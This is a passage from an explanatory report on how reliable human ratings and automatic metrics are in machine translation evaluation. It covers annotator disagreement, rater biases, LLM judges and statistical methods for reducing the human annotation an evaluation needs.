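| Major errors per segment | 0.22 | 1.68 | 1.74 |
| Groups that the scores could separate, out of 8 systems | 2 | 6 | 7 |

Some of the additional errors are trivial, since the lowest severity covers flaws that a native speaker might overlook. But the professionals also marked almost eight times as many major errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the rating method, because their in-house group used WMT's method and still found five times as many errors. However, the annotators were not the only difference, since the in-house group also had extra examples of major and minor errors to learn from and saw all eight translations at once.

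The extra care changed the order of the systems less than these figures suggest. By average score, 25 of the 28 pairs of systems kept the order they had in WMT's ratings. The main gain was that the professionals' scores separated systems that WMT's had left tied. The human reference rose from third to first by score, almost level with the best machine, but came third by weighted error count. Popov and colleagues think that the best machines may now be more accurate than the human translator but less fluent, a difference that a single score would not show. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose system was one of the eight and came fifth in both sets of scores.

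### Disagreement between annotators

Even trained professionals differ in strictness. Freitag and colleagues gave each MQM annotator about the same amount of work on the same systems, so the annotators' average penalties should have been similar. The averages ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 points for English to German, and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese to English. One German annotator marked many translations as awkward in style, while another hardly used that category.

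*Hy-MT3* includes a larger test from 2026, in which ten annotators who had majored in English each scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English on a scale from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. TransRubric, the developers' own LLM judge, also scored each translation ten times, with an average standard deviation of 3.3 points.

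The comparison is between ten different people and one judge run ten times. A fairer one would have one person rate the same text repeatedly, or use ten different judges. In their work on contrastive ESA, Zouhar and colleagues had annotators unknowingly score some translations twice. In a small trial with ordinary ESA, an annotator's two scores differed by 5.9 points on average, while two different annotators' scores differed by 15.9. Much of the spread among the ten annotators in *Hy-MT3* therefore probably comes from differences between people, and one person repeating the task may be almost as steady as the judge.

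Consistency also doesn't make a score accurate. A program that gave every text 85 would be perfectly consistent but useless. Suppose a translation deserves 60. Four annotators give it 40, 55, 65 and 80, and four runs of a judge give it 78, 80, 81 and 81. The judge is far more consistent, but its average is 80, while the annotators' average is exactly 60.

*Hy-MT3* also tests accuracy against a standard that translation experts made by revising and averaging the ten annotators' scores. The judge chose the same translation as the standard in 59.9% of pairs, compared with 54.7% for the average annotator and 61.3% for the best. The judge beat seven of the ten annotators, even though using their own scores to make the standard probably helped them. But guessing without ever declaring a tie would score up to 50%, so neither the judge nor the annotators did well.

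Lorenzo Proietti, Stefano Perrella and Roberto Navigli asked in 2025 whether metrics in general had reached this point. They included human annotators in the usual comparison of metrics, and found that the best metrics often ranked level with or above the annotators. They advise caution about calling this human parity, and ask whether researchers can still measure improvements in metrics.

The other studies give good reasons for caution. When a metric agrees with one group of people better than a second group does, the metric may be good, or the second group may be poor raters. Freitag and colleagues had found this pattern in the 2020 metrics, and those metrics failed to give the better, human translations higher scores. A trained metric also has an advantage over a single annotator, because it has learned the habits of a whole group of raters. If two careful annotators agree only moderately,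 a metric that agrees with them equally well may still have room to improve, but their ratings are so noisy that showing this would take many more.

### Random errors and shared ones

Random disagreement does less damage to a comparison of metrics than one might expect. Suppose a rating is the text's real quality plus a random error. Then

observed correlation = true correlation × √[V(quality) / (V(quality) + V(error))]

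where V is the variance. If the two variances are equal, the factor is 0.71. Two metrics with true correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 would appear to have 0.57 and 0.42. Both look worse than they are, but with enough texts they stay in the right order.

Errors that raters share are a bigger problem than random ones, because averaging more ratings does not reduce them and a metric with the same bias ranks higher.

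In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) examined what untrained raters pay attention to. They showed 780 crowdworkers five passages each, from stories, news articles or recipes, and asked whether a person or a machine had written them. The crowdworkers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, but only 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2020.

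That result alone could just mean that GPT-3 wrote well, so people's explanations are better evidence of a problem with their judgements. In a sample of 150, comments on form, such as spelling and style, were almost twice as common as comments on content. Some people took a feature such as formal language or a spelling mistake as proof of a human author, while others took the same feature as proof of a machine. After correcting for chance, their agreement with one another was close to zero, yet they answered "definitely" human or "definitely" machine about half the time, as they had for GPT-2.

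Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training. The best one, three practice passages with the answers explained, raised accuracy only to 55%, and the improvement was not significant for any one type of text. The crowdworkers judged whether a text seemed human, which is different from judging whether it is good, so the study doesn't show that people cannot rate quality. But they mostly looked at surface features, where current models rarely make mistakes.

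Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a bias in human ratings. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers, with a hidden instruction to sound either confident or cautious. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many outputs each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

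| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound confident | 2.2% | 24.6% |

In every style, the crowdworkers found errors in fewer answers than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for the confident answers. They also got the order backwards, finding the fewest errors in the confident answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per style and admit that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. They also noticed that the cautious answers were shorter and so had fewer claims to get wrong. That may explain why the cautious answers had fewer errors, but not why the crowdworkers marked more errors in them.

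A separate experiment tested which errors lower an overall score. One group of crowdworkers rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they liked, and another group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the user's input lowered it much less. Raters can see a refusal immediately, but they have to look up a fact to check it. In the experiment with hidden instructions, overall quality scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive other people found the text. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove assertiveness raises scores, since good answers may also come across as confident.

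A metric trained on such ratings is likely to learn the same preference, and testing it on similar ratings would count that preference in its favour. Translation is less exposed to this bias because raters who can read the source and take the time can check each sentence against it.

### How the rating set-up affects the result

Contrastive ESA, which shows an annotator several translations of the same document, is meant to reduce random disagreement. Zouhar and colleagues made two changes and tested them separately. They first rewrote the instructions, added a tutorial and replaced the free scale with steps of 5 points, each range with its own description. With one translation still on the screen, this lowered the average gap between two annotators' scores from 15.9 to 13.4 points. In a larger trial with other annotators and systems, showing three translations instead of one lowered the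 gap from 20.0 to 17.0, while showing two or four lowered it to 19.0.

Showing annotators several translations together can introduce new biases, such as harsher scores for a translation that appears beside a very good one. Zouhar and colleagues compared the scores that a translation received beside stronger and weaker neighbours. A stronger neighbour lowered its score by about half a point on average, much less than the usual difference between systems. Showing similar translations together made almost no difference.

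The number of translations on the screen affected the ranking. The human translation came fifth of ten, behind four machines, when raters saw one translation at a time, and third when they saw three or four. A metric that placed it fifth would have agreed with the first set of ratings and disagreed with the second, although the texts were identical.

WMT adopted contrastive ESA in 2026, the same year that LLM judges overtook chrF on single segments. The new ratings may explain that result, but so may WMT's changes to the languages, references, translation systems and segment-level statistic. Zouhar and colleagues did not test any metrics against their ratings. Separating these causes would require scoring the same metrics against both kinds of ratings for the same translations.

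Human ratings may miss some qualities entirely. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026) examined consistency across a document, such as keeping the same level of politeness or the same form of a name. WMT shows its annotators whole documents so that they can take this into account. In the study, ten professional translators used ESA to rate English-to-Korean translations presented as single segments, as normal documents, and as documents assembled from the segments of different systems.

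The average scores were 85.6 for single segments, 86.1 for normal documents and 86.9 for stitched ones. The annotators also marked about the same number of errors in each. But when raters were shown a normal passage and a stitched one side by side, they identified the normal one as the work of a single translator 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that the method is at fault, because ESA annotators score and mark errors in each segment and have no place to record a problem with the document as a whole.

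None of the 14 metrics tested on the same texts distinguished normal documents from stitched ones. This is inevitable for a metric that scores one segment at a time, but metrics designed to use the surrounding text did no better. Every metric whose ranking of systems was compared with the annotators' ranking agreed with it more closely on the stitched documents, probably because annotators gave up on the context there and judged each segment separately, as most metrics do. Scores for single segments explained 52% of the variation in scores for stitched documents, but only 20% for normal ones. The surrounding text therefore did influence the annotators, but its influence appeared in their scores only as disagreement with the metrics.

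This evidence covers only one language pair and 23 documents, and stitching creates only one kind of incoherence. It cannot produce a wrong pronoun, for example. Still, Korean marks politeness in its grammar, so a mixture of translators should be unusually easy to notice. A metric that detected inconsistency would gain nothing in WMT's comparison as long as the ratings don't account for it.

### Ratings and usefulness

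Most people want a translation for some purpose, such as following instructions or answering a customer, and one could test directly whether it serves that purpose. Freitag and colleagues mention two earlier proposals for such tests. In one, readers take a comprehension test on the translated text. In the other, readers fill in words removed from a human translation, using the machine translation as a hint. Clark and colleagues recommend measuring how useful a generated text is in practice instead of how human it seems.

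*Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (2022) applied the idea to translations that another program uses. The three tasks were answering questions, turning a sentence into a formal command, and tracking what a user wants in a dialogue. A system first translated the input, and the researchers recorded whether the program then succeeded at its task. For individual segments, the scores of all nine metrics they tested had a negligible correlation with success.

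If a user asks when the museum in Bern opens and the translation says Berlin, that one wrong word will make the answer wrong. A clumsy translation that keeps every name intact would still lead to the right answer. The tasks also differed in which translation errors made them fail, so no single score could fit all of them.

The result is weaker evidence against ratings than against metrics. The researchers compared metrics with task success, which human ratings might have predicted better. A text must also meet different requirements for a program than for a reader, and some of the tasks required an exact match, so a nearly correct output counted as a failure. The result concerns single segments and doesn't show whether the system that is better on average would also produce more successes.

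Ehud Reiter, whose review of BLEU came up earlier, compared metrics with surrogate endpoints in medicine, which are quick measurements, such as blood pressure, that stand in for outcomes that matter to patients, such as survival. A treatment can improve the surrogate and still harm the patient. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress them. A trial reported in 1989 found that two of these drugs increased deaths.

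In translation there are two substitutions in a row. The metric stands in for the rating, and the rating stands in for usefulness. Good correlations at both steps do not guarantee one between the first and the last. If a is the correlation between metric and rating, and b the correlation between rating and usefulness, the correlation between metric and usefulness can be as low as

ab − √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

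If a metric's correlation with human ratings (a) and the ratings' correlation with usefulness (b) are both 0.7, the lowest possible correlation between the metric and usefulness is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the metric might have no relation to usefulness at all. If a and b are both 0.9, the minimum is 0.62. The real correlation will usually be higher than the minimum, but researchers report a routinely and b rarely.

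WMT took a small step towards practical use in 2026 with a task in which metrics have to identify translations that contain no errors and could be published unchecked. The correct answers still come from annotators' error marks. Popov and colleagues' professionals, who took their time, marked far more errors than WMT's annotators had, so a translation may count as error-free only because its annotator read it quickly.

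### Testing metrics on damaged text

Researchers can avoid collecting ratings by damaging a good text, because they then know which version is worse. He et al. and Pimentel et al. used this method to find errors that MAUVE misses. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tried to replace ratings entirely with a three-step version of it.

1. A language model rewrites each reference at one of six levels of damage, from 0 (a paraphrase with the same meaning) to 5 (severe made-up content).
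2. Every metric scores the rewritten texts against the originals.
3. The researchers correlate each metric's scores with the levels of damage. A good metric gives lower scores to more heavily damaged texts.

This method ranks metrics without any ratings. Its ranking was checked against the one that human ratings produce on existing datasets. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the two rankings for each of the three models used to damage the text, all prompted with a few examples.

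| | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, Czech | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Answers to questions, English (MOCHA) | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Translation, Czech–Ukrainian | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Translation, English–Czech | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Translation, English–Icelandic | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The method worked well for the Czech answers and poorly for two of the three translation pairs shown. The Czech–Ukrainian figures are misleadingly high because ROUGE's usual software discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore failed completely on Ukrainian, and any method would have ranked it near the bottom. For summaries, the result depended on the model, with 0.83 for Qwen and 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout.

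Eigler and colleagues suggest that the English–Czech systems were too similar in quality for human ratings to rank the metrics reliably. If so, the ratings may be partly at fault. Another possible reason is that damaged references differ from real translations. A language model told to add a severe error changes the facts, while a good translation system is more likely to choose an awkward phrase or the wrong level of politeness. A metric could detect the first kind of error very well and still miss the second.

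### The human judgement behind each alternative

Eigler and colleagues wanted to do without human ratings, but they used them to test their method. They accept this, writing that human judgement remains the gold standard because text generation has no formal specification. They also had to describe the six levels of damage, which meant deciding that an invented fact is worse than a missing detail.

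The same is true of the other alternatives. Task success counts because people want the task done, and someone has to decide whether a nearly correct answer is a success. Medical researchers can check blood pressure against survival, but survival matters only because patients want to live. A text has no quality apart from what it does for the people who read or use it, so any measure of its quality depends on human judgement somewhere. This is the best defence of premise 2.

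The defence covers human judgement in general, but WMT's ratings are a particular kind, in which raters give each segment a number, often after less than a minute. People can make some other judgements much more reliably. Nearly everyone would agree that a translated prescription must keep the dose, whereas two professionals can easily differ by 15 points over a paragraph of news. A test of whether a metric penalises translations that change the dose relies only on the easy judgement, which people need to make just once, before the test.

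Asking raters a more specific question can also help. The Korean raters recognised a stitched document nearly nine times out of ten when asked about consistency, but the same defect did not show up in the scores from 0 to 100. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers were already answering a specific question about factual errors, so they instead needed more time, more knowledge or a stronger reason to look things up.

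## What a given correlation saves in human annotation

Developers can rarely afford enough human ratings to tell two similar systems apart, and a metric can be wrong however many texts it scores. Some researchers therefore have people rate a random sample of the texts, score all the texts with the metric, and use the metric's scores to reduce the random error in the average human rating. Developers still need raters, but the more strongly the metric correlates with human judgement, the fewer ratings they need.

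### Bias and variance

In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia treat human and automatic evaluation as two ways to estimate the difference between the average ratings two systems would get if people could rate infinitely many texts. An estimate from a few human ratings is correct on average but has high variance, meaning it changes a lot from sample to sample. An estimate from a metric run on thousands of texts varies little, but it may be biased, meaning it is wrong on average.

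Suppose system A is 1 point better than system B. If 100 human ratings estimate the difference with a standard error of 2.5 points, they will rank B higher about 34% of the time. With 2,500 ratings, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and they will rank B higher only about 2% of the time. Given enough texts, a metric that underrates A by half a point will almost always rank A higher, but one that underrates A by 1.5 points will almost always rank B higher, and scoring more texts makes that error more likely.

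Wei and Jia repeatedly resampled texts and ratings to estimate how much each source of error matters. They used 1,324 pairs of systems that translated into English at WMT between 2016 and 2019. The table shows how often each metric disagreed with the human ranking of a pair, and where the disagreement came from.

| | Total disagreement | Bias of the metric | Variance of the metric | Noise in the human ranking |
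|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 10.2% | 8.6% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| chrF | 12.4% | 10.5% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| BLEU | 14.1% | 12.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Even with unlimited text and perfect human rankings, these metrics would make only one or two fewer mistakes per hundred pairs, and the remaining mistakes come from bias. For summaries, ROUGE disagreed with people on 29.6% of pairs, and bias caused nearly all of those disagreements.

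A biased metric can still be more accurate than a small human evaluation. On average over the WMT pairs, BERTScore was as reliable as about 600 human ratings per system. This assumes the raters had no bias, but most were crowdworkers or researchers, whose rankings can differ from those of professional translators.

Wei and Jia calculate that confirming a 1-point difference between systems on a 100-point scale takes about 10,000 ratings, even if every annotator gives each text exactly the score it deserves. This many are needed because quality varies from one translation to another. The top five Chinese–English systems at WMT 2019 were within 3 points of each other.

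### Correcting a human average

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used a metric to correct for an unlucky sample. If the texts that people rated happen to be better than the system's usual output, the metric will probably score them above its average too. Statisticians call such a helper a control variate. Chaganty and colleagues first rescale the metric so that its score g has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over all the system's outputs. If y is the human rating,

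estimate = the average of (y − αg) over the rated texts

where α is the covariance between the metric and the human ratings. If 100 rated summaries have an average rating of 70, an average g of 0.2, and α is 5, the estimate is 70 − 5 × 0.2 = 69. Because g averages 0 over all outputs, the correction is as likely to push the estimate too high as too low, so it adds no bias.

From their variance formula, the share of ratings that this saves is

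saving = ρ² / (1 + γ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the metric and the average rating that many people would give each text. γ is the variance among different people's ratings of one text, divided by the variance in quality between texts. If ρ is 0.5 and γ is 1, using the metric reduces the number of human ratings needed by 12.5%. With the same γ, even a perfect metric would reduce it by only 50%, because it cannot remove the raters' random errors.

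Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on news summaries and answers to search questions, using 10,000 human judgements they had collected. It reduced the human annotation needed by only 7% to 13%. They also proved that no other unbiased estimator using the same information has a lower worst-case variance, so a different formula would not have helped without further assumptions.

Weak metrics were one reason for the small savings. Among the distinct answers to search questions, 56% were correct but had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5. One system correctly defined "onomatopoeia" but scored 0.23 because its wording differed from the reference.

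Random error in the ratings also limited the savings. For most of the questions that Chaganty and colleagues asked raters, γ was close to 1. Without random error, the same metrics would have saved about a third of the annotation. Asking raters to correct a summary instead of grading its overall quality lowered γ from 1.00 to 0.36. But a correction cost about $0.40 per summary and a grade $0.15, so more consistent ratings do not necessarily make an evaluation cheaper.

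### The prediction-powered estimator

Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to the difference between two systems, using a general statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Both systems translate the same sources. For each source, let d be the human score for system A minus the human score for system B, and let f be the same difference in metric scores. People rate L of the sources, and a further U have only metric scores. The estimate is

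difference = average d over rated sources + λ × (average f over unrated sources − average f over rated sources)

The number λ sets how strongly the metric corrects the human result. If λ is 0, the formula gives the ordinary human average.

Suppose people rate outputs for 100 sources, and A leads by 2 points on average. On the metric, A leads by 6 points on those sources but by only 5 on 2,000 others, which suggests that the rated sources happened to suit A. With λ = 0.5, A's estimated lead is 2 + 0.5 × (5 − 6) = 1.5 points.

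If the metric also overrates A by 10 points on every source, its averages become 16 and 15, but their difference is still −1 and the estimate is still 1.5. A bias that varies between sources also cancels out if people rate a random sample, because the metric's average error is then the same on rated and unrated sources, apart from chance. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any fixed λ, however bad the metric is.

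This also removes most of the danger from tuned systems. If a developer has tuned system A to the metric, A's scores will be too high on both groups of sources, and the excess cancels. The method doesn't depend on premise 4, because the developer checks the metric against new ratings of the systems being compared. If the metric works badly on those systems, it saves little annotation, but it doesn't systematically favour the wrong system. The method estimates what people would say on average, so any errors the raters share remain.

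The sample has to be random. WMT's 2025 ratings would not qualify. Lavie and colleagues explain that annotators saw only the half of the inputs whose translations differed most. A metric's average error on those inputs may not match its average error on the rest.

### From correlation to saving

The best λ is the one that gives the estimate the lowest variance. Write V for variance and C for covariance. The rated and unrated sources are separate samples, so their contributions add up:

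variance = [V(d) − 2λC(d, f) + λ²V(f)] / L + λ²V(f) / U

This is a quadratic in λ, and its minimum is at

λ = C(d, f) / [(1 + L/U) × V(f)]

Putting this value back into the formula gives

lowest variance = [V(d) / L] × [1 − r² × U / (L + U)]

where r is the Pearson correlation between d and f. The first factor is the variance with human ratings alone. Since that variance is inversely proportional to the number of rated sources, the second factor is the share of them that the developer still needs. The saving is therefore

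saving = r² × U / (L + U)

When unrated sources are plentiful, U / (L + U) is close to 1 and the saving is about r².

| Correlation of the differences | Unrated sources plentiful | Four unrated for each rated | One unrated for each rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 7% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 51% | 32% |

If a metric has a correlation of 0.5 with human ratings and there is plenty of unrated text, 750 rated sources are as informative as 1,000 without the metric. Halving the annotation requires a correlation of about 0.71.

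Squaring the correlation removes its sign, so a metric that reliably disagrees with people can also reduce annotation. In the invented table near the start, the metric gave the higher score to the translation that people liked less on all three passages. The correlation between the metric's score differences and the human ones is −0.904. If that pattern held over many passages, λ would be negative and the metric would save about 82% of the annotation.

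### Tests on WMT data

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024, each with human ratings for more than 1,000 sources. They treated the difference in average ratings over a whole dataset as the true value. They then repeatedly drew 20 to 200 sources with their ratings and 800 without, and checked how well each method estimated that value.

The 95% confidence intervals based only on an LLM judge from the GEMBA family were very narrow, but they contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining the judge with human ratings raised coverage to about the intended 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than with human ratings alone.

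To compare metrics, Gao and colleagues average r² over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. The table gives this ratio for the metric that saved the most human annotation in each dataset and for three familiar metrics.

| Dataset | Best metric | Its saving | COMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 14.0% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
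| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 10.2% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 9.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | COMETKiwi | 18.6% | 14.9% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | COMETKiwi-XXL | 10.1% | 9.6% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX-24 | 12.4% | 11.2% | 7.9% | 4.3% |

Trained metrics saved the most annotation every time and BLEU saved almost none, but even the best savings are modest. With MetricX, an English–German evaluation that needs 951 ratings, or about 13 hours of work, would need roughly 150 fewer, or about two hours less work.

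The ratio is a good guide to how many human ratings a metric saves in practice. Gao and colleagues also counted the ratings a developer would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two systems, with and without each metric. Across metrics, the number of ratings saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the dataset.

Metrics rank differently by how much annotation they save than by how well they agree with human judgements of whole systems. For Czech to Ukrainian, MetricX-24 came 11th of 25 by soft pairwise accuracy but saved the most. For Japanese to English, GEMBA-MQM came 3rd of 35 by soft pairwise accuracy but 16th by saving. A metric can identify the better system every time and still save nothing if it gives that system the same lead on every source. To save ratings, it has to predict how the lead in human ratings varies across sources.

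Predicting the difference between two systems' scores on the same text is harder than predicting the score of a single translation. In the Czech–Ukrainian data, the correlation with human scores, averaged over metrics and pairs of systems, was 0.43 for single translations and 0.25 for differences. One likely reason is that guessing from the source, as the source-only sentinel did, doesn't help when both systems translate the same text.

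Rating both systems on the same sources is still worthwhile, and it often saves more annotation than a metric does. In the three datasets from 2022, using different sources for each system would have more than doubled the variance of the human estimate, so a developer would have needed more than twice as many ratings.

These datasets predate the strongest LLM judges. At WMT 2026, the differences in Gemini 3.6 Flash's scores had a correlation of 0.736 with the differences in human scores, and squaring that gives an estimated saving of 54%. The real saving is probably lower, because WMT calculated the correlation over all pairs of systems together, so it also rises when a judge gives higher scores to the systems that are better overall. COMETKiwi's correlation for English to Chinese in 2023, calculated in a similar way, was 0.60. Its square is 36%, about twice the actual saving of 18.6%.

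Very small samples cause problems because the developer has to estimate λ and the variances from the same few ratings. In simulations with 20 rated sources and no real difference between the systems, the standard significance test found a difference 7% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. For small samples, Gao and colleagues recommend a permutation test, whose false positive rate stayed close to 5%. Like soft pairwise accuracy, their method averages segment scores, so it may not suit BLEU and chrF in their usual form.

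### Reading a score difference without any ratings

A developer who cannot buy any ratings for new systems has to use people's ratings of earlier systems to judge whether a gap in metric scores is large enough to matter. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) compares metric score gaps between pairs of systems with a large collection of human judgements, and works out how often people preferred the higher-scoring system at each size of gap. Suppose people preferred it in 65% of past cases with a gap of 1 point and in 80% of cases with a gap of 2 points. A developer who wants to be right four times out of five would then ignore gaps below 2 points.

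The same method makes different metrics comparable. If people agree with a 2-point gap on one metric as often as with a 0.5-point gap on another, the two gaps are equally strong evidence. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* comes with a tool for converting gaps between metrics.

A significance test on the metric's scores estimates whether the gap would persist on other texts, not whether people would notice it. As the test set grows, the p-value for even a tiny gap approaches 0, but people don't become any more likely to notice the difference. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, the accuracy associated with a given gap, unlike the p-value, stays stable as the test set grows.

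The earlier figure from WMT 2025, about 3 BLEU points for an 80% chance of a significant difference in human ratings, sets a stricter standard because people's average preference for the higher-scoring system must also be statistically significant. That threshold depends partly on how many ratings WMT collected, since more ratings make smaller differences significant. A gap of 1 or 2 points is still some evidence that the higher-scoring system is better.

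All such thresholds rely on premise 4 because they assume that new systems resemble the old ones. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* found that its thresholds also held on other test sets, but it had too little data to examine many special cases. A threshold derived from untuned systems would make a developer too confident about a tuned one. Differences in system design can mislead in the same way. When BLEU underrated the hand-edited Arabic–English entry in 2005, a larger gap in scores would have made a developer more confident in the wrong choice.
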